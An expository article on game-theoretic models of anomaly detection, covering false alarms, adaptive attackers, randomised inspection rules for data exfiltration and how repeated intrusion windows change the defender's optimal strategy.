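# Repeated and Multi-Stage Attacks on Anomaly Detectors: From Single-Round Games to Intrusion Campaigns

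## Anomaly detectors, adaptive attackers and the language of games

An anomaly detector scores events by how far they depart from normal behaviour and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Organisations use such detectors to look for network intrusions and financial fraud. Attackers can often guess roughly how a detector works and adapt to it, so researchers have modelled detection as a game between a defender who sets the detector and an attacker who tries to evade it. In many of these models the attacker acts once, the detector either raises an alarm or does not, and the game ends. Real intruders often move from machine to machine, take data over days or weeks, and try again after a failure. A detector that does well in the one-shot model may therefore do worse against them.

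### How a detector decides what is unusual

An anomaly detector needs a model of normal behaviour, a score and a threshold. Suppose an office wants to detect stolen files leaving through its employees' cloud folders. For a month it records how much each user uploads every hour, then fits a probability distribution to the data. One user, for example, uploads nothing in most hours and a couple of megabytes in a few. The fitted distribution is the model of normal behaviour. The score of a new hour is how improbable its upload would be under that distribution, and the software raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. Working detectors use several measurements at once, called features, such as the number of connections or their length, but the logic is the same.

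Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, in which experts decide beforehand what bad behaviour looks like and the software searches for it. Signatures find known attacks and tend to miss new ones. An anomaly detector may catch new attacks, as well as someone who logs in with a stolen password and then does nothing that a written rule forbids. But it flags whatever is unusual, and most unusual events in an office are innocent, such as somebody joining a new project or backing up a laptop before a holiday.

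*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the trade-off in setting a detector's threshold. A low threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, but the defender has to investigate many false alarms. A high threshold gives analysts fewer alerts to investigate but lets attackers do more damage undetected. A detector can therefore be useful even if it catches nobody. If it forces an intruder who would otherwise take 100 MB an hour down to 5 MB, it slows the theft by a factor of twenty.

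### Why false alarms limit sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of malicious events that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign events that it flags. An analyst cares about the chance that an alarm is real, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious.

If a network produces one million events a day, ten of them malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag nine of the malicious events and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the alarms will be real. At five minutes an alarm, analysts would need more than 800 hours to review a single day's alarms.

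In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(malicious, given an alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is one in 100,000, the term containing *f* dominates. Raising *d* to 100% adds one true alarm a day. Cutting *f* helps more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one benign event in 111,000.

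Axelsson did the same calculation for a hypothetical installation with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

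He also acknowledged that one of his assumptions fits anomaly detectors less well. An intruder who uses a stolen account may behave oddly for a long time, producing many more malicious records. If 1,000 of the million events in the earlier example came from the intruder, the same detector would produce 900 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be true. That ratio is still poor, but an analyst who noticed that all 900 true alarms came from one account would have a much easier job.

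Game models account for false alarms from the start. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, penalize the defender for each one. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, instead impose a hard cap on the false-positive rate, set at 5% in their experiments. On a stream of a million events a day, a 5% cap would permit 50,000 false alarms. It makes sense only where the detector classifies fewer, larger units, such as an hour's total traffic, so interpreting a false-positive rate requires knowing what unit the detector classifies.

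### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker chooses his actions based on how the detector works, whereas a failing pump vibrates the same way whether or not an engineer has fitted a sensor. Adapting usually has a downside for the attacker, since blending in with ordinary traffic means giving up part of what the attack was for. Dritsoula and colleagues centre their model on this trade-off.

Petrova and colleagues describe an attacker who has taken over a computer and wants to send out a 100 MB file as fast as possible, hidden in the owner's Dropbox folder. He knows that a detector adds up the traffic in one-hour windows, and that the owner seldom uses Dropbox and never uploads large files. Sending everything at once would make that hour's total stand out, but sending a little at a time would take all day. The detector receives only the sum of his uploads and the owner's, so he must also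 allow for whatever the owner sends in the same hour.

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, a "black-box" attacker has little or none but may still be able to submit inputs and see the results, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst opponent it could meet. The taxonomy also separates evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a detector that is already trained, from poisoning, in which he tampers with the data that the detector learns from. Poisoning was already a concern with the early anomaly detectors, which all learned what was normal by themselves. Axelsson warned that an attacker might train such a system to accept him.

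Attackers can adapt using simple methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the software had marked as uncertain and found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without running any optimisation. This is one sample from one product, but it gives some reason to doubt that the fully informed attacker in the game models is typical. That attacker is better read as an upper limit on what an opponent could do.

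### Players, strategies and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A *player* is someone who makes such decisions and cares about the result. Here the players are the defender and the attacker. Ordinary users of the network are not players, because they work without regard to either of them.

A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for choosing actions, such as "inspect every upload above 20 MB". A *payoff* is a number that measures how well a player does when each side has picked a strategy. In the game of Petrova and colleagues, the attacker's expected payoff is the reward from an action multiplied by the chance that it escapes detection. An 80 MB upload with a 50% chance of detection has an expected payoff of 40, and a 50 MB upload with a 10% chance has one of 45. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the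 highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If an attacker faces these odds and has only these two options, its best response is to send 50 MB.

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Data theft can roughly fit this definition, but false alarms do not, because they take up the defender's time without benefiting the attacker.

Suppose an analyst can inspect one of two servers each night. An intruder who raids the other server gets files worth 3 from server A or 1 from server B, but he gets nothing if he picks the server under inspection. The game is zero-sum. If the analyst always inspects A, the more valuable server, the intruder raids B and gets 1 every time. (The 2019 survey describes the same flaw in systems that direct all their investigations at high-value targets.) A *randomised strategy*, or mixed strategy, chooses each option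 with a set probability. If the analyst inspects A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, the intruder gets 0.75 on average from raiding either server. With any other probabilities, he would get more on average from one of them.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this example, the analyst inspects A with probability 3/4 and the intruder raids A with probability 1/4. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the solution when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker observes it and responds. An intruder who has watched the analyst for months may know that A gets three inspections in four, but not where the analyst will be tonight. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how police at Los Angeles airport used ARMOR, a program built on this idea, to place road checkpoints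 and dog patrols.

In a zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of options, Nash and Stackelberg equilibria give the same answer, but in other games they can differ. In a small game that Korzhyk and colleagues construct, a player who commits to an even chance between two options gets 2.5 on average, but gets 1 if both players move at once. For a large class of security games, they prove that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender need not know whether the attacker is watching. The proof fails once the attacker can hit several targets at the same time, and in their experiments the two solutions then differed in a relatively large share of games, so results for a single attack do not automatically carry over to several.

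### One intrusion, several steps, repeated encounters

In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that handles medical claims in the United States. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate Finance Committee that they entered on 12 February with compromised credentials, through a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. They then moved from system to system and copied data out, and they deployed ransomware nine days after entering. They took data unnoticed for more than a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

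This was a *multi-step attack*, meaning an attack whose goal needs several linked actions, each of which the defender may observe. Some steps must come before others, since an attacker cannot copy records from a machine he has not reached. *DeepChronos* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case and the SolarWinds intrusion to explain that such attacks are hard to detect because the steps may happen on different machines and days, and each may look too ordinary to justify an alarm. A login with the right password looks like any other, and servers inside a company connect to each other all the time.

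A *multi-interaction attack* is one in which the attacker meets the same detector repeatedly and can learn from it or change it. Suppose an intruder goes through the same stages of entry and movement, then spreads the copying over five days, against a detector that totals uploads once a day. On Monday he sends 200 MB and nothing happens. He has learned something about the threshold, or perhaps only about the analysts' backlog, and on Tuesday he may try 300 MB. If the detector also relearns what is normal every night, Monday's 200 MB is now part of its data, and Tuesday's upload looks slightly less odd than it otherwise would. In NIST's terms, the intruder has a form of query access, and the nightly retraining also gives him some control of the training data.

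An attack can have either property without the other. A spammer who sends variants of one message until one gets through the filter repeats a single step. An intruder who enters a network, moves through it and copies data within ten minutes takes several steps but has hardly any time to learn. Researchers also often study only one of the properties. Burkow and colleagues built the detection system DeepChronos to recognise attacks in several phases, but they assume that attackers do not delay, reorder or skip phases to evade it. Petrova and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts perfectly but acts only once.

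A model with one action and one verdict fits some parts of the five-day intrusion well. At entry, the intruder chooses how to log in, and the detector flags the login or lets it pass. One day's upload works the same way, with the amount as the action. The model can even cover the whole intrusion. Dritsoula and colleagues let the action be a list of features, which can include the attacker's path through a network, so a complete five-day plan can count as one action if the intruder fixes it in advance and the detector judges it once, at the end. They also suggest interpreting the attacker's penalty for detection as the value of the future attacks he loses, which reduces the future to a single number.

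Such a model leaves out whatever happens between one action and the next. It cannot represent an intruder who makes Tuesday's upload larger because Monday's got through, a detector that retrained overnight, or an analyst who sees a strange login on Monday and therefore looks harder at a small upload on Thursday. To describe the analyst, a model needs a belief (a probability of intrusion that she updates with each observation) or a test that adds up weak evidence over several days. A single-round model also leaves out the timing of an alarm. At Change Healthcare, an alarm on the second day might have saved much of the data, but by the ninth day the intruders had already copied data out and were deploying the ransomware.

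## The single-round game and how it is solved

The single-round model leaves out much, but researchers can solve it, and in the simplest case the best detection rule can be written in one line. The easiest version to start with is the one by Petrova and colleagues, which builds on the work of Dritsoula and colleagues.

The defender moves first and chooses a rule *c*, where *c*(*f*) is the probability that she inspects an event *f*. In general *f* is a list of feature values, but it can be a single number, such as the megabytes in an upload. The attacker knows the rule and chooses an action *f* with reward *R*(*f*), which he loses if she inspects it. His expected payoff is therefore

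(1 − *c*(*f*)) × *R*(*f*).

Benign events follow a probability distribution that both players know. The average of *c*(*f*) over that distribution is the false-positive rate, which may not exceed a fixed cap. Within that limit, the defender tries to minimize the attacker's best payoff. The game is zero-sum because false alarms are limited by the cap instead of being counted in the payoffs, and its solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

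### A rule that leaves the attacker indifferent

Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to an expected payoff of at most *V*. Then (1 − *c*(*f*))*R*(*f*) must be no larger than *V* for every action, which means that *c*(*f*) must be at least 1 − *V*/*R*(*f*). Actions worth *V* or less need no inspection, because the attacker cannot earn more than *V* from them even if they always get through. Inspecting anything more often than this minimum would add false alarms without lowering the attacker's best payoff, so the defender uses exactly the minimum:

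*c*(*f*) = max(1 − *V*/*R*(*f*), 0).

Under this rule, every action worth more than *V* has an expected payoff of *V*. A bigger theft is more likely to fail, by just enough to cancel its extra value, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one of these actions to another.

The benign distribution does not appear in the formula, and the rule depends on an event only through its value to an attacker. An event useless to a thief never triggers an inspection, however bizarre it is, while a fairly ordinary one may if a thief would profit from it. Normal behaviour matters only for setting *V*. If honest users often make large uploads, the defender uses up her allowance of false alarms sooner and has to concede more.

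The remaining task is to find *V*. A lower *V* requires more inspections, which raise the false-positive rate, so Petrova and colleagues search by bisection. They start with the interval from zero to the largest possible reward and compute the false-positive rate at the midpoint. If the rate is above the cap, *V* must be higher, so they keep the upper half. Otherwise they keep the lower half. They repeat this until the interval is as narrow as they want.

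### An example with uploads

Suppose benign uploads are spread evenly between 0 and 100 MB, the attacker's reward is the size of his upload, and the defender may flag at most 5% of benign uploads. The best fixed threshold flags everything above 95 MB. The attacker then sends 95 MB and is never flagged.

With the randomised rule, the false-positive rate is the average of 1 − *V*/*f* over the uploads between *V* and 100, with zero for all the smaller ones. Writing *v* for *V*/100 and integrating gives the equation

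1 − *v* + *v* ln *v* = 0.05.

Bisection starts at *V* = 50, where the false-positive rate is 15.3%, far too high. At 75 the rate is 3.4%, which leaves some of the allowance unused. The rate is 8.1% at 62.5 and 5.5% at 68.75, and the search converges to about 70.1. At this value, the defender inspects an 80 MB upload about 12% of the time and a 100 MB upload about 30% of the time. She has the same number of false alarms as before, but the attacker's best expected payoff has dropped from 95 to 70.

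The fixed threshold performs badly because it spends the whole allowance on uploads between 95 and 100 MB, and the attacker loses very little by avoiding them. The randomised rule spreads the same number of inspections over everything above 70 MB. The advantage is large even under a strict cap:

| Cap on false positives | Attacker's best payoff, fixed threshold | Attacker's best payoff, randomised rule |
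|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 86 |
| 5% | 95 | 70 |
| 10% | 90 | 59 |

The defender can carry out this rule with a random threshold. For each event, she draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and inspects the event if *c*(*f*) is at least that number. A draw of 0.1 sets the threshold at about 78 MB. If the draw is above 0.3, which happens for 70% of events, she does not inspect the event, whatever the value of *f*.

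Randomising helps the defender only if the attacker cannot see the current draw and has to respond to the probabilities instead. If he could see it, he would send 100 MB whenever the detector was off and stay just under the threshold otherwise. His average payoff would then be 95, the same as against the fixed threshold. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about choosing which links of a network to monitor.

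### When the detector sees only a total

So far the detector has judged each upload separately, so the defender could tell what that upload would be worth to a thief. In the Dropbox case, she sees only the combined traffic. A total of 90 MB might all be the owner's, or it might be 80 MB of stolen files and 10 MB of the owner's holiday photographs. She therefore doesn't know the attacker's reward, which the formula for *c*(*f*) requires.

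Adding the owner's traffic to the attacker's upload can hinder him as well as hide him. Suppose the owner's hourly uploads are again spread evenly between 0 and 100 MB, and the defender flags any total above 95 MB, which still gives a false-positive rate of 5%. An attacker who sends 50 MB now escapes only if the owner sends 45 MB or less. His best choice is 47.5 MB, which escapes detection 47.5% of the time and gets him about 22.6 MB on average, compared with 95 MB when the detector judged his upload by itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because the theft is now added to benign activity instead of being a separate event.

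A rule for totals is harder to calculate because each attack can lead to many different totals. An attack's chance of detection is an average of *c* over those totals, so changing *c* for one total changes that chance for many attacks. The defender therefore has to choose all the inspection probabilities together, and Petrova and colleagues offer two methods for doing so.

One method is linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best values of many unknowns under linear constraints. Dividing each feature into steps turns the space of possible events into a grid of cells. The unknowns are *V* and an inspection probability for each cell. The program finds the smallest *V* such that the attacker earns no more than *V* on average from any attack and the false-positive rate stays within the cap. The number of cells limits how finely the features can be divided. The grid could have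 1,000 steps with one feature but only four steps per feature with five. Cells that large contain a lot of benign activity, so the defender cannot inspect them often, and the attacker picks the most profitable point inside one.

The other method trains a neural network that takes an event's features and outputs an inspection probability. The method adapts exploitability descent, which *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) introduced to improve a strategy directly against its worst-case opponents. In each round of training, the program searches for the attacker's best response to the current network by trying at least a few hundred random actions and improving each in small steps. It then adjusts the network so that it is more likely to inspect that action, with a penalty that grows for as long as the false-positive rate is above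 the cap. The attacker's best response then changes, so the next round searches for it again.

After training, the defender chooses two of the networks saved during it and randomises between them. The mixture's false-positive rate is the weighted average of the two networks' rates. The attacker's best payoff is at most the weighted average of his best payoffs against each network, because he does not know which one he faces.

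The proofs of convergence in the 2019 paper cover strategies stored as tables, not neural networks, so the evidence for the network method has to come from experiments. Petrova and colleagues first tried it on artificial data in the simpler game, where bisection gives nearly the exact answer. With 20 features, the attacker did about 6.5% better against the network than against the optimal rule. The grid method was already more than 15% worse than optimal with five features. The grid was faster with one feature, taking a tenth of a second while the network took nearly an hour, but with ten features it did not finish within 24 hours, while the network took about three and a half hours.

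When the detector saw only totals of three features, the average false-positive rate on fresh data also exceeded the 5% cap, reaching 6.7% for the grid and 5.5% for the network. The defender has to estimate normal behaviour from a sample, and new data will differ slightly from that sample.

### A test on DNS traffic

Petrova and colleagues then tested the neural network on data from a real network. Computers use DNS to look up a website's numerical address from its name. Most networks let these queries out, so an attacker can smuggle data out by splitting it into pieces and hiding the pieces in the names he looks up.

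The data consisted of 20,000 anonymised queries. The researchers grouped queries to the same domain within each 20-second window. Each group's features were the total length of its queries, their total entropy (roughly, how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The researchers defined the attacker's reward as length multiplied by entropy, as a stand-in for the amount of stolen data, and kept the 5% cap.

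The attacker's best expected payoff was 58.75 against the game-trained detector. It was 85.83, or 46% more, against the best of four standard anomaly detectors, which used principal component analysis. Two of the other standard detectors did about as well as that one, and the payoff against the worst was 131. The attacker's best action against the game-trained detector was also a smaller theft, worth 147 if undetected, compared with 167 to 232 against the standard detectors.

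This is good evidence that ignoring the attacker's aims makes a detector less effective, but the attacker in the experiment was simulated by a search over 30,000 sampled actions. The researchers also scored every detector on the reward they had used to train their own, a reward the standard methods had no access to. The comparison did not include a standard detector with a randomised threshold, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from randomising and how much from knowing what the attacker wanted. The experiment used three features and one data set, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

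Theory gives some reason to expect a gap of this kind. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) compares a "passive" detector, which treats its inputs as unaltered, with a "proactive" one, designed on the assumption that an attacker has altered them. The attacker is penalised for distorting his behaviour in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and disguised versions, which measures how fast observations from one distribution give evidence against another. As the penalty approaches zero, the passive detector's detection rate falls to zero. At the same false-alarm rate, the proactive detector does better than the passive one, but worse than a detector that faces no attacker.

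### How much randomising is worth by itself

A defender who does not want to train a new detector can instead randomise the threshold of the one she has. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) measures how much she would gain by doing so. It starts from a detector's ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Each point on the curve is an operating point, one possible setting of the detector.

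The running example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. He decides how many to try per second, and the defender decides how many login attempts per second will trigger an inspection. The attacker gains more from guessing faster but is penalized if the defender catches him and blocks his address. The defender loses from both false alarms and missed attacks. Some attackers in the model are not strategic and behave the same way whatever the defender does, so the threshold also has to work reasonably well against them.

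Lisý and colleagues solved this game for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. In the Stackelberg solution, the defender mostly used the threshold that suited the non-strategic attackers, but switched to much lower ones often enough to make strong attacks unattractive. Strategic attackers responded by more than halving the intensity of their attacks. Across 34 further curves, randomising reduced the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20% (15% on average) compared with the best single threshold. In the Nash solution, where the defender does not commit in advance, the average reduction was 9%.

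These savings depend on assumed costs, and some of the settings would be hard to use in practice. In the solution they describe in detail, the defender spends 13.5% of her time at a threshold with a false-positive rate just below 80%. That alone adds almost 11 percentage points to the average rate, which would mean more than 100,000 extra false alarms a day on the previous section's network of a million daily events. A hard cap like the one in Petrova and colleagues' game would rule this out.

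They also found that in some games the exact optimum needs infinitely many thresholds, but a modest number comes close to it, and even two can substantially reduce the defender's losses. Another finding is that a common shortcut fails against strategic attackers. Engineers usually discard an operating point if a random mixture of two others has a higher detection rate for the same average number of false alarms. But the mixture changes what a strategic attacker does, so it may increase the defender's losses.

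### Attackers who keep what they take

In the game of Petrova and colleagues, an attacker who is detected gets no reward. This fits spam filtering, since nobody reads a blocked message. It fits malicious phone apps less well, because the attacker has already made money by the time the app store removes the app. Dritsoula and colleagues model this second case. Their attacker keeps *R*(*f*) even if he is detected, but detection carries a fixed penalty. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms.

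The false-alarm cost makes the game non-zero-sum. But this cost depends only on the defender's choice, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change which action he prefers. The game therefore has the same equilibria as the resulting zero-sum game, and linear programming can solve it.

In equilibrium, the defender randomises over thresholds on the attacker's reward. With 20 possible events, this reduces the search from more than a million ways of sorting them into suspicious and innocent to 21 threshold rules. Over the range where the defender randomises, each extra unit of reward must raise the attacker's expected loss from detection by one unit. If the attacker loses 120 when detected and gains 1 from each additional hit on a server, the probability of detection must rise by 1/120 with every hit.

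The attacker also randomises, but only among the most rewarding actions, and he chooses each of these in proportion to how often honest users choose it. If he used an action too often relative to honest users, the defender would always flag it, and if he used it too rarely, she would never flag it. She is willing to randomise only if her expected gain from catching him equals her expected loss from false alarms, and this proportion makes them equal. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), had found the same pattern in a simpler game, where a spy who wants to raid a file server hides among spammers who mostly attack the mail server.

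One of their later experiments tests whether adding a feature to a detector helps the defender. At first she counts only how often someone accesses a valuable server. She then adds a count of that person's failed connections, which tends to be high for people scanning a network for weaknesses. Her payoff rises sharply while the attacker is unaware of the new feature. Once he finds out, she loses most of that gain, though her payoff stays higher than it was with one feature. Testing a new feature on last year's attacks measures the temporary benefit, because those attackers did not know about the feature.

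### Attackers whose aims are unknown

All the rules so far require the defender to know what the attacker wants. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relax this requirement. Their defender knows the possible attacker types and the probability of each, but not which type she is facing. They also object to the payoffs used by Dritsoula and colleagues, because a fraudster does not usually keep the money when the bank blocks the transfer. In their model, the gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one can be any functions of the attacker's action.

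Consider a single type first. Suppose an action earns him *U* if it goes undetected and costs him *D* if it does not, and the defender wants to hold him to a payoff of *G*. The smallest detection probability that achieves this is

(*U* − *G*) / (*U* + *D*),

or zero if that is negative. This formula covers both of the earlier games. If detection simply wipes out the reward, *D* is zero and the formula becomes 1 − *G*/*U*, the rule from the upload example. If the attacker keeps his reward and pays a fixed cost, *U* + *D* equals that cost, and the probability of detection rises in a straight line with the reward, as Dritsoula and colleagues found.

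With several types of attacker, the defender calculates this probability for each type and uses the largest. Suppose one type of thief wants as many megabytes as possible and another wants engineering drawings. A 10 MB upload of drawings is worth 10 to the first and 50 to the second. If the defender is prepared to concede 70 to the first and 30 to the second, she doesn't need to inspect the upload to deter the first, but she must inspect it 40% of the time to limit the second's expected gain to 30. She therefore inspects it 40% of the time. She chooses how much to concede to each type by weighing the likely losses to each against the losses from false alarms.

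The rule is practical to learn because the defender needs only one number for each type of attacker, however many features the detector uses. Roussillon and Loiseau show that she can find these numbers from a sample of labelled events, without first estimating how normal users behave. As the sample grows, the probability that she misses the exact optimum shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the problem.

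They illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments by European customers, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replaced the real fraudsters with an adaptive one who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through, and charged the bank a fraction of the amount for each legitimate payment it blocked. The trained rule flagged payments of €700 about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%. By the formula, the bank limited the fraudster's expected gain to roughly €70 a payment in the first case and €630 in the second. The illustration uses only one type of attacker, so it does not test the part of the theory that deals with unknown aims. Even in the full model, the defender has to know what each possible type of attacker wants.

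### Shared assumptions

In all of these games, normal behaviour follows a fixed distribution that the attacker cannot change, and an inspection always exposes an attack. The second assumption favours the defender, because an analyst may well mistake a malicious upload for a harmless one, particularly after many false alarms. If she recognises only half of the attacks she inspects, the 30% inspection rate for a 100 MB upload gives a 15% chance of catching it, and the attacker's best payoff in the example rises from 70 to 85.

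The games also involve an attacker who knows the defender's rule, or can work it out, and plays his best response. Real attackers may know less, which only helps the defender. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, distinguish internal attackers, who know how much a computer normally uploads, from external attackers, who do not.

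A mistake about the attacker's reward is more serious. In the upload example, the defender never inspects anything below 70 MB. If the file the attacker wants is 60 MB and worth 200 to him, he takes it without risk, and the guarantee that he cannot earn more than 70 fails. A mistake about normal users does less harm when the detector judges each event separately. The defender gets more or fewer false alarms than she planned, but the limit on the attacker's payoff still holds because its formula does not include the benign distribution.

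Finally, the attacker acts once and the game ends with the verdict. Roussillon and Loiseau have a version in which the defender adjusts her rule after every event, but each attacker still responds only to the current rule. Dritsoula and colleagues present their game as a step toward a model in which the same two players meet many times, which would need the single-round solution to calculate the value of each encounter.

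## Why one round can understate the risk

Suppose an intruder can upload every hour, and the defender uses the randomised rule from the upload example, with its 5% cap on false positives. She judges each hour without any record of earlier ones. In a single hour, uploads of 70 MB and 100 MB are each worth about 70 MB to the intruder on average, but over 100 hours the two choices lead to very different results.

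### The upload example over 100 windows

Assume the defender makes a new random draw every hour, and that detection ends the attack but leaves the intruder with whatever he took earlier. If he uploads 70 MB an hour, he never faces an inspection and leaves with 7,000 MB after 100 hours. If he uploads 100 MB an hour, he runs a 30% risk of detection each time. On average, he completes 2.3 uploads before he is caught and leaves with about 234 MB.

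| Upload per hour | Chance of inspection | Expected gain in one hour | Expected gain over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 0% | 50 MB | 5,000 MB |
| 70 MB | 0% | 70 MB | 7,000 MB |
| 71 MB | 1.3% | 70 MB | 3,970 MB |
| 75 MB | 6.5% | 70 MB | 1,070 MB |
| 80 MB | 12% | 70 MB | 566 MB |
| 100 MB | 30% | 70 MB | 234 MB |

Adding a megabyte to the 70 makes no difference to the intruder in one hour, but over 100 hours it reduces his total by more than 40%.

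The general result takes only a few lines. Let *R* be the reward from an upload and *V* the payoff that the defender concedes in the single-round game, about 70.1 here. If *R* is larger than *V*, the upload gets through with probability *V*/*R*. Let *d* be the continuation factor, meaning the chance that an intruder who has escaped detection can still use the next window. (The owner might replace the laptop, for example.) The first window is worth *V* on average. Each later window is worth *dV*/*R* times the one before, because the intruder must still have access and must get past one more inspection. Adding up the series gives

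total = *V* / (1 − *dV*/*R*).

Among uploads that the defender sometimes inspects, the intruder's total falls as *R* rises, so smaller uploads are better for him. If she never inspects, his total is *R*/(1 − *d*), which grows with *R*. His best choice is *R* = *V*, the largest reward that never triggers an inspection, which earns him *V*/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.99, an uncaught intruder has 100 windows on average. The formula then gives 7,009 MB for uploads of size *V* and 229 MB for uploads of 100 MB, close to the figures for exactly 100 windows. Varying the size from hour to hour would not help him, because no upload is worth more than *V* in its own hour and an upload of size *V* never puts the later hours at risk.

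These totals are calculated from the single-round formula that Petrova and colleagues published, and they do not report the totals themselves. The expression has a precedent in Durkota and colleagues' analysis of a game with repeated windows in which detection ends the attack. They derive *aP*/(1 − *dP*) for an insider who adds *a* megabytes to a user's normal traffic and escapes detection with probability *P* each time. Replacing *a* with *R* and *P* with *V*/*R* gives the formula above.

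The advantage of 70 MB over 100 MB depends on what detection does and how often the defender draws a new threshold. If detection only blocked that hour's upload, 100 MB an hour would also bring in about 7,000 MB. The expected total is the same if the defender draws one threshold and keeps it, as in Durkota and colleagues' game. An intruder who sends 100 MB then has a 70% chance of succeeding every time and a 30% chance of being detected on the first upload. In both cases the expected loss is 100 times the single-round figure.

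### A rule designed for repetition

The defender can greatly reduce this loss without raising more false alarms. Even a small risk of inspection strongly deters an attacker who will return, because he would lose all his future uploads if caught. She can therefore spread her inspections more thinly to include smaller uploads.

Suppose she wants to hold the intruder's total to *W*. An upload that gets through gives him *R* now and a future worth *dW*, so its chance of getting through can be at most *W*/(*R* + *dW*). With *d* at 0.99 and the same 5% cap, the smallest total she can achieve is about 788 MB, roughly a ninth of his total under the single-round rule. She now inspects a 70 MB upload about 7% of the time and a 100 MB upload about 10% of the time, and any upload above 8 MB has some chance of being inspected. She must draw a new threshold in every window, because if she keeps one throughout,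 she cannot get the intruder's best total below 7,009 MB.

The new rule is worse against an intruder who acts only once. He can send 100 MB with a 90% chance of success, for an expected payoff of 90 MB instead of 70. The defender therefore needs a rough estimate of how long intruders stay.

A single-round model can produce the same rule if its penalty for detection includes the future theft the intruder would lose. Roussillon and Loiseau's formula for one type of attacker, (*U* − *G*)/(*U* + *D*), gives exactly the inspection probabilities of the repeated game when the gain *U* is *R*, the loss from detection *D* is *dW* and the conceded payoff *G* is (1 − *d*)*W*. In the example, a detected intruder loses about 780 MB of future theft. But the modeller cannot simply pick that number, because the value of future theft and the rule depend on each other.

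Dritsoula and colleagues interpret their own detection penalty this way, but they acknowledge that some effects, such as cooperation that players sustain by threatening future punishment, are "exposed only when the repeated interaction is modeled explicitly". The substitution works for the upload example because the game is the same in every window until the defender catches the intruder. It would fail if the intruder learned something from each window or if the detector changed.

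Durkota and colleagues tested repeated theft on real traffic, using 12 weeks of Google Drive uploads from 5,864 users, divided into six-hour windows. They capped false positives at 1% and used a discount factor of 0.9. They grouped the users by how much they normally upload and gave each group its own thresholds. An insider who replaced his normal uploads with stolen data could expect to take 23.7 MB against the best randomised thresholds, 33.6 MB against the best fixed ones, and 65.3 MB against the simpler policy of flagging the top 1% of each group's uploads.

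These totals depend heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, the total for this insider is ten times the value of a single window, so the best randomised thresholds let the insider steal about 2.4 MB a window. At 0.99, the same thresholds would let the insider steal about 237 MB in total. The three policies would rank the same, but estimating the likely size of a theft from the model requires knowing how long an intruder can stay.

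If the user's normal uploads continued during the theft, the insider could expect to steal only 3.6 MB against the best randomised thresholds. He would have to leave room for whatever else the computer sent, and in every window the combined total might cross the threshold.

### What an attacker gains from repetition

Repetition can give an attacker more attempts, a way to reach his goal in pieces, information about the detector, and influence over it. The intruder who takes 7,000 MB benefits only from having more windows and a goal he can divide, because he knows the detector's rule from the start and the detector never changes.

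The value of extra attempts is clearest when the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a detector stops 95% of attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

This figure assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for him. If the defender has a 10% chance of shutting him out for good after each blocked attempt, his overall chance of success falls to about 34%, however long he continues. The figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the detector blocks a message because of a link that appears in all 50 versions, trying the other 49 will not help.

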